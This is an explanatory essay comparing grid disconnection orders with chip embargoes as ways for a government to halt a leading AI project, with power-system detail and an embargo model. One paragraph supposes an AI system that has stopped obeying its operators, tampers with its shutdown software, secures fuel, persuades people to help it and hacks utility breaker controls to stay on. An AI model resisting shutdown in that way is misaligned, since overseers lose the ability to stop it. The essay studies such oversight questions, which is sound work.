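# Cutting electricity to an AI data center: how fast it works compared with a chip embargo

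## How an AI data center gets its power, and what it means for a cutoff to bind

An AI data center is a warehouse-like building, or a campus of them, full of chips that train AI models and answer users' requests. It needs a supply of chips and as much electricity as a city. A government that wanted to stop the company or state program with the most advanced AI (the leading project) could ban the sale of new AI chips to it, which is a chip embargo, or issue a disconnection order, which is a lawful instruction to stop delivering grid power to a named site. Cutting the power could stop the project much sooner, because chips can't run without electricity, while an embargo leaves the project's existing chips running. Whether it does depends on how power reaches the chips, who controls the switches along the way, and how much backup power the site has.

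### From the power plant to the chip

Power plants feed transmission lines, which carry electricity long distances at high voltage because this wastes less of it in the wires. A large data center usually connects directly to this high-voltage network rather than to the neighborhood lines that serve houses. The connection runs through a substation, which contains transformers that change the voltage and circuit breakers, switches that can interrupt very large currents. *Rethinking Data Center Power*, by the engineering firm HDR, describes a typical 100-megawatt site where the substation preferably has two independent feeds from the utility, so that losing one does not stop the site.

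*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes how a data center usually steps down the voltage of its incoming supply. A transformer first lowers it to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts, and a medium-voltage network distributes the power through the building. Further transformers lower it to around 400 volts for the rows of server racks. A power supply unit in each rack then converts the alternating current to direct current at 54 volts. Newer designs skip some of these steps, but that matters little for a cutoff. If the grid supply stops, everything downstream loses power unless an on-site source takes over.

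Some of the electricity never reaches a chip. Cooling can take 30 to 40% of a site's total at the top of the range, and it isn't optional: as Meier and colleagues note, a site that loses its cooling has to shut its computers down to protect them. So a site that wants to keep computing through a power cut has to keep its fans and pumps going too. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

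PUE = total energy the facility uses ÷ energy its computing equipment uses

A PUE of 1 would mean that all of a data center's electricity went into computing. Meier and colleagues cite an average of about 1.56 across data centers and 1.09 at Google's sites.

### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity. Energy is the amount it uses over a period, or power multiplied by time. A site that draws one megawatt (a million watts) for one hour uses one megawatt-hour. The difference matters in a cutoff because a grid connection can supply power up to its megawatt limit indefinitely, while a battery or fuel tank holds a fixed number of megawatt-hours, and how long those last depends on how fast the site uses them.

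Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, lists a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data center now running, with about 1,037 megawatts of "IT power", the capacity its computing hardware needs (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Amazon owns the chips there, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses them.

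Epoch AI bases that figure on satellite images, permits and company statements. It says its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The figure also excludes cooling. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch assumes by default for Amazon's sites, the whole campus would need around 1,240 megawatts and would use roughly 30,000 megawatt-hours in a day at full power.

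A site's capacity also differs from the power it draws at any moment. Meier and colleagues put an AI training center's baseline demand at 60 to 70% of its peak, with bursts above that, because the chips work and pause in unison. In *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik 2026), a microgrid executive says that half the demand of a gigawatt site (1,000 megawatts) can switch on and off every few seconds. Exactly how long a given reserve would last is therefore hard to calculate from capacity figures alone.

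### Who owns the wires and who runs the grid

Two kinds of organization stand between the power plants and the site, and people often confuse them.

The utility owns the wires to the site and sells or delivers the power. At New Carlisle, the utility is Indiana Michigan Power, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), which worked with Amazon on the high-voltage equipment, as DataCenterNews reported. The boundary between the utility's equipment and the customer's can be clear. In planning slides presented to the regional grid operator, PJM's *TEAC* (2024), AEP proposed two new 345,000-volt stations to serve 1,100 megawatts of new demand in the New Carlisle area for an unnamed customer. AEP's stations contain the breakers and meters. Six short links run from each one to a separate "customer station", where the customer becomes responsible for the equipment. At New Haven, also in Indiana,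 AEP (2026) likewise planned lines that end at customer-owned stations.

Engineers call this border the point of interconnection. *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, defines it as "the location of electrical connection between one system and another." The border can move. Charlton (2026), in *The Substation Is No Longer Someone Else's Problem*, writes that data center operators increasingly buy and sometimes run substations that utilities used to provide. He heads a firm that tests such equipment, so he has an interest in the trend. But even if the customer owns its whole substation, a grid-connected site still depends on lines owned by someone else, who can open a breaker upstream.

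The grid operator balances supply and demand across a whole region, moment by moment, by telling power plants how much to produce. For New Carlisle the operator is PJM, whose region covers 13 states. PJM owns no power lines or generators, according to its *Keeping the Lights On*, though it directs the operation of the high-voltage grid. Regional operators like PJM are not part of any government and have no enforcement authority over power plants, lines or substations, according to the Department of Energy's *How it Works*. Regions with such an operator account for about two-thirds of US electricity demand. Elsewhere, mainly in the Southeast and the West, utilities also do this balancing themselves.

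When supply runs short and milder measures have failed, the grid operator orders load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the wider grid from collapsing. The operator tells each utility how much demand to drop, and the utility chooses the circuits and disconnects them. In February 2021, when severe cold knocked out power plants across Texas, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, had its member utilities cut off customers in rotation over three days. A disconnection order against a data center would likewise have to reach the company that controls the breakers, whoever signed it.

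### What stands behind the grid connection

A site may have up to four things to fall back on when grid power stops.

The fastest backup is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries or flywheels. It takes over immediately and powers the computers for seconds or minutes until other power arrives. Many AI training halls have no UPS for their chips, because training runs save their progress at intervals and can restart from the last saved point.

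Some sites also have larger batteries. HDR describes these as brief backup, enough to move data and network traffic elsewhere. Operators also install them to smooth out the swings in demand that AI training causes, so a site with a large battery can't necessarily keep running through a long cut.

Backup generation comes from on-site engines, mostly diesel, that normally run only when the grid fails and can run only until their fuel is gone. New Carlisle has these generators, and the building-by-building timeline in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) treats unfinished ones as a sign that a building is not yet operating.

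Finally, some data centers use behind-the-meter generation, meaning power plants on the customer's side of the utility meter that supply the site directly from day to day. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, expect such plants to power about 3 gigawatts of US computing capacity by the end of 2026. NERC uses the term only for generation that shares a point of interconnection with the site it serves, but Holbrook and colleagues also apply it to sites with no grid connection, where a disconnection order would have no effect.

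### Flows and stocks

The grid stores very little electricity, so operators must keep supply and demand continually in balance, according to the Department of Energy. A site without its own reserves can't run on power delivered even a second earlier.

A chip embargo limits how many chips a project can add, but the chips it already has keep working. Epoch AI estimates that in June 2025 the New Carlisle campus had seven buildings in operation, with computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that by October 2026 it had eighteen buildings and the equivalent of 818,000. If an embargo had ended all chip deliveries in June 2025, the project would have missed out on the later 518,000. That would have been a serious loss, but the project could have gone on computing with the first 300,000. A power cut, if it works, stops the installed chips from being used for as long as the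 cut lasts.

Energy can also be stored, which blurs the contrast between electricity as a flow and chips as a stock. A full diesel tank or a charged battery lets a site keep running for a while after its outside supply stops. A gas-fired plant behind the meter replaces the site's dependence on grid power with dependence on pipeline gas, which is also a flow.

### Binding time

A cutoff binds when the project's computing actually falls. Binding time is the time from the decision to cut a supply until that happens, and for electricity it has three parts:

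binding time = time to issue the order + time to carry it out + time that on-site reserves last

Issuing the order means finding the legal authority, drafting the instruction and getting it to the right company. To carry it out, the utility's staff must accept it, coordinate with the grid operator (which has to handle the sudden loss of a city's worth of demand) and open the breakers. Opening the breakers can be quick, but the decisions and coordination beforehand may well take longer. Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar (2026), in *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections*, report that ERCOT requires remotely operable disconnect devices at every point of interconnection of a large site, so nobody in Texas should need to drive to a substation.

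How long the reserves last is, to a first approximation, just division:

reserve time (hours) = usable stored energy (megawatt-hours) ÷ power drawn (megawatts)

A hypothetical campus that draws 1,200 megawatts and has 2,400 megawatt-hours in reserve can run for two hours. Its operator could stretch the reserve to four hours by switching off half the load, but computing would fall immediately, so by the definition above the cutoff would already have partly bound. If the on-site engines are too small for the full load, computing also falls immediately to the level they can support, however much fuel is in the tanks. The size of the drop therefore matters as well as its timing. If a behind-the-meter plant can carry the whole site, the site can keep running for as long as fuel arrives. A disconnection order alone would then never bind, and the government would need a second order, to the fuel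 supplier.

This is also why a drop in a site's grid demand is poor evidence that its computing has dropped. Holbrook and colleagues describe two arrangements in Texas, approved by May 2026, that pair a data center with an existing power plant. When ERCOT instructs them to, the plant has to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes, and the data center has to reduce its consumption or switch to backup. A data center that switches to backup complies in full and the grid gets its electricity, but the chips needn't slow down, so the same instruction could fail to halt an AI project.

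Outsiders may not know in advance how long a data center can run on its own resources when disconnected from the grid. In May 2026, NERC recommended that large sites give this information to their utilities and grid operators on request, but the guideline is voluntary.

The same sum applies to a chip embargo. Someone has to issue the ban, and someone has to stop the shipments. The reserve is the stock of installed chips, which lasts as long as the hardware works and is worth running.

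The sum leaves out the time governments need to reach a decision. That could be hours in an emergency or years of argument, and it depends more on politics than on power lines or chip shipments. Leaving it out makes the comparison simpler than it would be in practice. A government might hesitate far longer before cutting off a customer that uses as much power as San Diego than before adding a company to an export blacklist. If so, counting that delay would reduce the speed advantage of cutting electricity.

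## Four views on whether electricity is the lever to reach for

The idea of controlling a thinking machine through its power supply is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC Radio, imagined people keeping intelligent machines subordinate by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentioned this only in passing, while explaining why many people dislike the thought of a machine that thinks. He said we would feel humbled even if it worked, but he did not argue that it would.

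There are four main views on whether to stop an AI project by cutting its electricity, and they conflict less than they seem to. Some people think a power cut would stop a project sooner than anything else could. Others think on-site power plants would keep the data center running. A third group thinks nobody would order the cut or carry it out in time. A fourth would rather control chips, even though that takes longer.

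### Electricity binds first

The case for electricity has three premises:

1. Chips need power at every moment, so a disconnection order, unlike an embargo, acts on the chips a project already has.
2. A leading project can't easily hide or move. It needs hundreds of megawatts in one place, along with land, cooling and high-voltage lines. A smuggler can carry chips across a border, but nobody can carry off a campus like New Carlisle.
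3. Large sites depend on official permission. Their owners need permits and a grid connection, and utilities already have procedures for cutting off customers in an emergency.

If all three are true, a government with authority over the utility can stop the project's computing sooner than it could by restricting chips.

Ulrik Horn, who describes himself as an expert in the electric grid, relies most on the third premise. In a short online post, he argues that the grid already has "kill switches" and close ties to national security agencies. He says regulators could require a switch for data centers without mentioning AI, because the sudden behavior of such large customers can endanger the grid. He also thinks grid rules would be easier to pass than AI laws, because even local newspapers hardly cover them.

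*The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (2025) argues more broadly that energy supply gives governments a key lever over AI development, because they can approve, restrict or modify energy projects. That is plausible, but controlling energy projects is different from cutting power to a running data center. Refusing a grid connection prevents a future site from opening but, like a chip embargo, does nothing to the chips already running elsewhere. The paper's argument supports the claim that governments can use electricity to influence AI, but not the claim that electricity is the fastest way to stop it.

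Another argument for cutting power applies if the danger comes from an AI system that has stopped following its operators' instructions. Such a system might tamper with the software that would normally shut it down. The utility's circuit breakers are outside the data center and belong to a different company, so the system would have to deal with a power cut separately. To stay on, it might need to secure fuel, keep the cooling running and persuade people to help it. But utilities operate many of their breakers remotely, and a system good at hacking might also attack the software that controls them.

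A more modest version of this view treats a power cut as one safeguard among several, valuable because it would fail for different reasons than the others. Smuggling can undermine a chip embargo but doesn't help a site that has lost its power, while a gas turbine that keeps a site running after a disconnection order doesn't supply it with new chips. This version doesn't require electricity to be the fastest lever, only that cutting it would sometimes work when the other safeguards didn't. That makes it much easier to defend, but a government can't use it to decide what to do first.

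### On-site supply removes the advantage

A disconnection order cuts off only the power a site draws from the grid. The government can speed up the order, but the company running the site controls how long its reserves last. If it expects a cutoff, it can buy more fuel tanks, more engines or a power plant.

Data centers also have commercial reasons to depend less on the grid. One "kill switch" law lets utilities forcibly disconnect large noncritical customers, including data centers, during grid emergencies. pv magazine quotes James Roth of Bloom Energy, who calls the risk of sudden shutoffs "simply unsustainable" for operators that have promised their customers continuous service. Bloom sells on-site power equipment, so Roth has a commercial interest in this argument. But if he is even partly right, each law that makes disconnection easier also gives data centers another reason to rely less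 on the grid, and cutting their electricity would become less effective the more openly governments prepared to do it.

The grid's emergency plans would not help stop a data center from computing, because they rely on on-site power. In August 2026 the grid operator PJM proposed a procedure that would make data centers use backup generators when electricity runs dangerously short, according to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot. A site could comply fully and keep its chips running, as it could under the Texas arrangements.

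The strength of this objection depends on the kind of on-site supply. If a site has enough diesel for two days, a disconnection order would take two days longer to work. That delay could matter a great deal in an emergency, but cutting electricity would still be faster than an embargo that took months. The objection defeats the case for electricity only if a site can power itself for about as long as an embargo would take to reduce its computing. A gas plant with a steady pipeline supply might manage that, but diesel engines probably wouldn't without continued fuel deliveries.

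People who favor cutting electricity can respond by widening the order to cover all of the site's energy, not just grid power. A government could tell the site's owner to shut down its generators, or tell the fuel supplier to stop deliveries. It could also limit on-site generation in advance, as a condition of connecting to the grid. The argument from physics would then still hold, since a gas turbine also stops without fuel. But this approach requires more orders to more companies, each of which could cause delay, and the owner of the generators may be the company the government is trying to stop.

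### Nobody at the switch would act in time

In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener questioned the claim that learning machines pose no new danger because "we can turn them off when we feel like it". He replied that to turn them off effectively, we would have to know whether the danger point had come (quoted in Goodreads' *Cybernetics Quotes*). A breaker can open in a fraction of a second, but that speed is of little use if people take a year to decide whether to open it.

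Someone must have the legal authority to order the cut, and both that person and the people who carry it out must want to do it or at least be unwilling to refuse. Otherwise, it doesn't matter how quickly the power can technically be cut.

There are some signs that the mandate is missing. PJM said in August that it had no current authority to curtail power to data centers and would need cooperation from others. In Britain, Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centers in an AI emergency. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. Presumably both men thought ministers did not clearly have such powers already. The government had not endorsed Sobel's proposal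 when A-Team Insight covered it in *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*.

The harder problem may be that the people who could cut the power have reasons not to. A utility earns money by delivering power, and a large data center may be one of its biggest customers. Its engineers work to prevent outages. Ministers have to consider the voters and businesses that use the AI and the investors who paid for it.

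Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects these pressures to grow. In *The Closing Window*, he asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI by the time they want to. He argues that people, companies and armed forces will come to depend on AI, so restricting it will do more visible harm, and that AI companies will gain money and political influence they can use to oppose restrictions. He is writing about restraint in general rather than power cuts, but if he's right, governments will become less willing to cut the power as AI becomes more capable, which is also when they are most likely to need to.

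A power cut is especially prone to this problem because it stops both the training of a dangerous new model and every older model serving users at the same site. Barnett would ideally let existing, safer systems keep running, partly because this would make restraint cheaper and more popular. He treats powering off chips as a last resort for countries that can't trust less drastic ways of checking what the chips are doing.

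Binding time doesn't include a government's hesitation before it decides, but it does include the delay if a utility challenges the order in court.

Horn's proposal is a partial answer. If regulators settled the authority and installed the switches in advance, officials would have fewer legal questions to resolve in a crisis. He also expects the military to act quickly on threats to the grid. His proposal seems to do more to give officials the authority to act than a reason to, since a dangerous AI project need not threaten the grid. Rules that pass because few people notice them also may not survive the attention drawn by their first use against a major company.

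### Chips are slower to cut off but harder to replace

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for controlling chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They begin with how much the most advanced AI depends on computing power. The computing power used to train notable AI models had doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. A project that can't get more chips will struggle to keep up with others that can.

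They then argue that governments can control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI, because it has four useful properties:

- **Detectability.** Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that draw a lot of power.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it. A published algorithm, by contrast, is available to anyone who downloads it.
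- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and measure their performance.
- **Supply chain concentration.** Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them.

An embargo depends mostly on the fourth property, a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues report that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. TSMC makes its best chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print tiny circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing AI chips. New suppliers can't quickly fill a gap, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

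Later authors have mostly kept this argument and added comparisons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares chips with goods under export controls meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one. The paper also says the best chips are hard to stockpile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives essentially the same four reasons for focusing on chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that if governments could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that the chips were being used harmlessly, they could be confident that nobody was secretly developing dangerous AI. Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and urges governments to preserve it.

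Sastry and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms and human talent, but not with electricity, so none of this shows that chips are a better lever than electricity. Electricity would do fairly well on their criteria. A large site's power use is easy to detect (which is part of what makes its chips detectable), and a meter measures it precisely. A utility can exclude a customer by opening a breaker, at least if the customer has no other supply. The argument for chips over electricity therefore depends on their more concentrated supply, which makes them harder to replace. Many companies can make a diesel engine or a gas turbine, so a site that loses one source of electricity can turn to another, while a project that loses access to TSMC's chips has no comparable supplier.

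An embargo can also reach across borders, whereas a government can order a disconnection only where it has authority over the utility, normally within its own borders. Sastry and colleagues note that the concentrated chip supply chain lets a handful of countries decide which others receive compute. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If the leading project is in another country whose government supports it, no foreign government can lawfully order its power cut, and an embargo may be the only one of the two options available.

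Supporters of chip controls generally don't claim that the controls work quickly. Sastry and colleagues discuss a government "compute reserve" that would buy most new AI chips and release them gradually. They point out that this would slow AI progress rather than reverse it, because it wouldn't affect access to existing compute. The same is true of an embargo, which only blocks new chips.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to track high-end chips and stop smuggling. They have in mind smugglers who supply terrorist groups and small pariah states, which have few advanced chips. A leading project already has hundreds of thousands, so denying it more is a much weaker measure than denying a terrorist group its first thousand. I think this is why arguments for chip controls can sound stronger than they are when the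 aim is to halt the leader.

Future chips might remove the delay. Sastry and colleagues describe hardware that would stop working unless it sent a regulator proof that its owner was using it legitimately. A regulator could then halt installed chips without cutting their power. Sastry and colleagues called such mechanisms highly speculative in 2024, and Barnett wrote in 2026 that chip monitoring needed to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

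Existing controls also have gaps. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls depend on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when dealers divert chips through third countries, and prevent banned customers from renting equivalent computing power online, but the controls provide none of these abilities. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so even a perfectly enforced embargo would not stop a project's abilities from improving.

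### Which views can be true together

Cutting electricity is the faster option for a particular site if a disconnection order would constrain the site sooner than an embargo would. Nobody disputes that chips stop without power, but people who stress on-site supply think the reserves could last too long for the order to work faster. People who doubt that anyone would obey think the order would take too long to carry out, or that no government would decide to give it. Both objections could be true, and either could be enough on its own.

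Supporters of chip controls can accept that cutting electricity works faster. They disagree with supporters of electricity cuts mostly about what a government should want. If it needs to stop a training run this week, speed matters most. If it wants to keep a project from growing for years, it needs to cut off something the project can't replace. Cutting electricity is then less attractive, because the project can buy turbines to generate its own.

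A government could also use both. A power cut could stop the site while an embargo prevented the project from equipping another one. Chip policy could also make power cuts more effective. Barnett proposes gathering large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and encouraging smaller customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. This would leave fewer places to disconnect, but it would put more users at each site, making a cut politically harder.

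A government might lack the political will for an embargo as well as for a power cut. The American restrictions show that a government will deny chips to a foreign rival, but not that it would deny them to its own leading company, whose success it may regard as a national advantage.

The remaining disagreements come down to four questions:

- **How slow is a chip embargo?** The longer it takes to reduce computing, the more delay a power cut can tolerate and still be faster.
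- **How long can a site run without the grid?** A few hours or days would leave electricity well ahead of a slow embargo. A self-sufficient site would make a disconnection order useless by itself.
- **Who can cut the power, and would they?** The answer may differ between a grid emergency, for which utilities have rules and practice, and an AI emergency, for which they may have neither.
- **What survives a cut?** If the project has copies of its models and enough chips at other sites, stopping one campus quickly may achieve little.

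## How long a chip embargo takes to reduce computing

Soon after a chip embargo stops deliveries, a project starts to fall behind the computing growth it had planned. Its computing takes far longer to drop below the level on the day of the ban, because installed chips keep working until they break. The binding time ends only when that drop happens. Missing its growth targets could still hurt a project badly, but that doesn't help a government that wants to halt dangerous work already under way.

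### The embargo model

Let C0 be the computing power of the installed stock on the day of the ban. Suppose that without a ban the stock would double every d months, so that after t months the project would have

planned computing = C0 × 2^(t/d)

A complete embargo means that no new chips arrive. If a fraction f of the stock fails each month and the project can't replace it, what remains is

computing under the embargo = C0 × (1 − f)^t

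The shortfall is one minus the ratio of the second figure to the first. It grows quickly when d is short, even if no chips fail.

Epoch AI's data give a fairly narrow range for the doubling time d, about seven to nine months. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total capacity of AI chips from all major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) finds that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing power sold each quarter grows at a steady rate for long enough, total capacity ends up growing at that rate too. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales were growing faster in 2023, about sixfold a year, so the doubling time of total capacity is probably lengthening from seven months toward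 nine.

A leading project's computing power may grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or doubled every six months. It also estimates that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A range of 7 to 10 months for d is therefore somewhat slow for a leading project, and makes an embargo look slightly weaker than it might be.

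Over that range, and ignoring failures for now, the planned stock would grow by 23 to 35% in three months. A project stuck at C0 would then be 19 to 26% below plan, but would still have the same stock as on the day of the ban. A training run that had already started could finish on the chips it started with. The embargo would instead limit the next run, which the project had planned to make bigger.

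A shortfall in computing may slow AI research by a smaller percentage than the shortfall itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model of AI development in which quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles the pace of research. Gan assumes this relationship rather than estimating it. Under this assumption, a shortfall of 19 to 26% would slow research by 10 to 14%. After a year, the shortfall would be 56 to 70%, and research would be 34 to 45% slower than planned.

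The loss would be larger for some uses, such as running AI agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold over the same year. Li's index also counts memory and the links between chips, and a project without new chips would miss improvements in those too. If the project's capacity for agents had been growing at the world's rate, a three-month embargo would leave that capacity 32% below plan.

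### How fast chips fail

AI clusters break down often, but most breakdowns don't destroy a chip. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta trained OPT-175B, an early large language model, on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips and had to restart the run more than 105 times in 60 days, or about once every 14 hours. A restart only shows that something interrupted the job, and the cause can be a software bug, a loose cable or a chip that works again after a reset. Counting every restart as a dead chip would therefore overstate the losses, putting them at over a tenth of the 992 chips in two months.

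The same paper cites a cluster of 3,000 chips whose average time between failures peaked at 56.6 hours, or about 13 failures a month. Even if each failure had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only 0.4% of its chips a month, or 5% a year.

IBM saw much higher hardware failure rates in its AI clusters, 2 to 5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If an embargo also stopped vendors from repairing or replacing anything, and each failure disabled one chip for good, the project would lose 6 to 14% of its computing in three months and 22 to 46% in a year. This is close to a worst case, since technicians can often combine parts from two broken servers into one that works. Still, it suggests that a ban covering spare parts and repairs could reduce computing noticeably more than a ban on new chips alone.

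Operators also keep machines in reserve. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records from Delta, a large AI system, to estimate that bigger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cover chip failures. A project under embargo could use up that margin before its useful computing fell.

Existing chips are unlikely to age out of use soon enough for an embargo to reduce computing quickly. Owners often retire chips long before they stop working, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A project that can't buy newer chips has a good reason to keep using its old ones.

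Rental contracts might matter more than the chips' age. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing under long-term contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If a government also ordered cloud companies to stop serving the project, the project could lose access to installed chips within hours. That order would work much faster than an embargo, but it would be a separate measure and wouldn't affect chips the project owned.

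### Chips on the way, stockpiles and smuggling

So far the model assumes that the stock stops growing on the day of the ban. In practice some chips will be on trucks, in warehouses or in half-finished buildings. Epoch AI's documentation allows for a lag between the date Nvidia records a sale and the date OpenAI can use the chips, though it gives no length. Call the lag L. If the ban doesn't stop the project from installing what it has already bought, the stock keeps to its planned path for L months and only then starts to shrink:

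computing after L months = C0 × 2^(L/d) × (1 − f)^(t − L)

The table shows the shortfall assuming no failures, first for an embargo that stops growth at once and then for one with three months of chips in the pipeline. The three-month figure is illustrative. The low end of each range is for a doubling time of 10 months, and the high end is for 7 months.

| Months after the ban | Below plan, growth stops at once | Below plan, three-month pipeline |
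|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19–26% | 0% |
| 6 | 34–45% | 19–26% |
| 12 | 56–70% | 46–59% |
| 24 | 81–91% | 77–88% |

The pipeline affects the binding time more than the shortfall. By the time it is empty, the project has 23 to 35% more computing than on the day of the ban, and failures must cancel that gain before computing returns to its original level. With d at 7 months, this takes about nine months from the day of the ban if 5% of the stock fails each month, about 18 months if 2% fails, and about six years if 0.4% fails. With d at 10 months, the gain is smaller, and failures of 5% a month would cancel it about seven months after the ban. An embargo with a three-month pipeline therefore takes at least about seven months to bind, even with failures at the top of IBM's range, unless the government also stops the project from installing chips it has already received.

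A stockpile works like a longer pipeline. If a project has spare chips equal to a fraction S of its installed stock, it can stay on its planned path for

extra time (months) = d × log2(1 + S)

A stockpile half the size of the installed stock would last about four months if the plan is to double the installed stock every 7 months, and about six months if the plan is to double it every 10. Because the planned growth is exponential, each month takes more chips than the last.

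Large stockpiles of chips are expensive, and the chips become outdated while they sit unused. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand still exceeds supply, so a leading project would normally put its chips to use unless it lacked the electricity to run them. It might stockpile chips if it expected a ban, and a year of public debate about an embargo would give it time to order them in advance.

Even a small number of smuggled chips can make up for chip failures. Suppose a project planned to double its computing every 7 months, and a tenth of the new chips it planned to add get through. After a year it would have 23% more computing than on the day of the ban, before counting failures, but 63% less than planned. An embargo with this much smuggling can keep a project far behind its rivals without ever reducing its computing.

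Smuggling on the scale found so far wouldn't keep a leading AI company growing at its usual pace. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia to China. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figure covers more than chips, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that all the chips smuggled through Malaysia were worth about a month of Anthropic's spending.

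### More from the same chips

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that better methods, which need less computing for the same result, have had the same effect each year as increasing computing about 3.5-fold. If that continued, a project with a frozen stock of chips would still gain the equivalent of doubling its computing every six or seven months.

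Algorithmic progress probably wouldn't keep up its pace for long under a chip embargo, because researchers test new methods by running experiments, which need chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of algorithmic progress settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of computing for experiments. If that computing stops growing, the model implies that researchers keep finding improvements, but each year's gain is proportionally smaller than the last. The adjustment takes some months, so an embargo would slow algorithmic progress least at the start, when a government in a hurry would most want a slowdown.

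The model's most contestable assumption, which the paper acknowledges, is that computing is the only bottleneck in research. This rules out AI systems making up for missing chips by doing the research. That possibility looks less remote than it did in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a heavily redacted study in November 2026 suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, AI systems that do research also need chips, so an embargo would limit how many of them a project could add.

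### The controls on China

The American controls on China are the closest real test, though they have never been a complete embargo. When the US first imposed them in October 2022, Nvidia responded by selling China slightly weaker chips, which the US took another year to restrict. In July 2024, 21 months after the first rules, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the outlet 36Kr that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Other developers may have felt the shortage earlier without saying so publicly, so 21 months is at best a rough estimate of the delay. DeepSeek was short of the chips it wanted for growth, but it kept computing, and within about six months it released models that competed with the best American ones.

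By 2026 China's shortfall in computing power was large. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses its own Ascend chips and has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

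Chinese computing was still growing more than three years after the controls began. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei nearly doubled its capacity in under four months, from the equivalent of 66,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2025 to 130,000 in January 2026. It was still much smaller than the largest American site at the time, which had the equivalent of about 470,000.

This fits the model, which predicts a widening shortfall but little or no drop in computing. It's weaker evidence about how much of the shortfall the controls caused. American companies might have bought most of the world's AI chips anyway because they had more money, and nobody can observe how many China would have bought without the rules. China also has its own chip industry, though it is far behind, while an American company under a ban at home would have no such alternative supply.

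Chinese developers have made capable models despite the shortfall. In a controlled test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A government worried about what a project's AI can do might therefore find the AI still dangerous after four years of chip controls.

### AI progress during the wait

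How much an embargo's delay matters depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. One measure of that improvement is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

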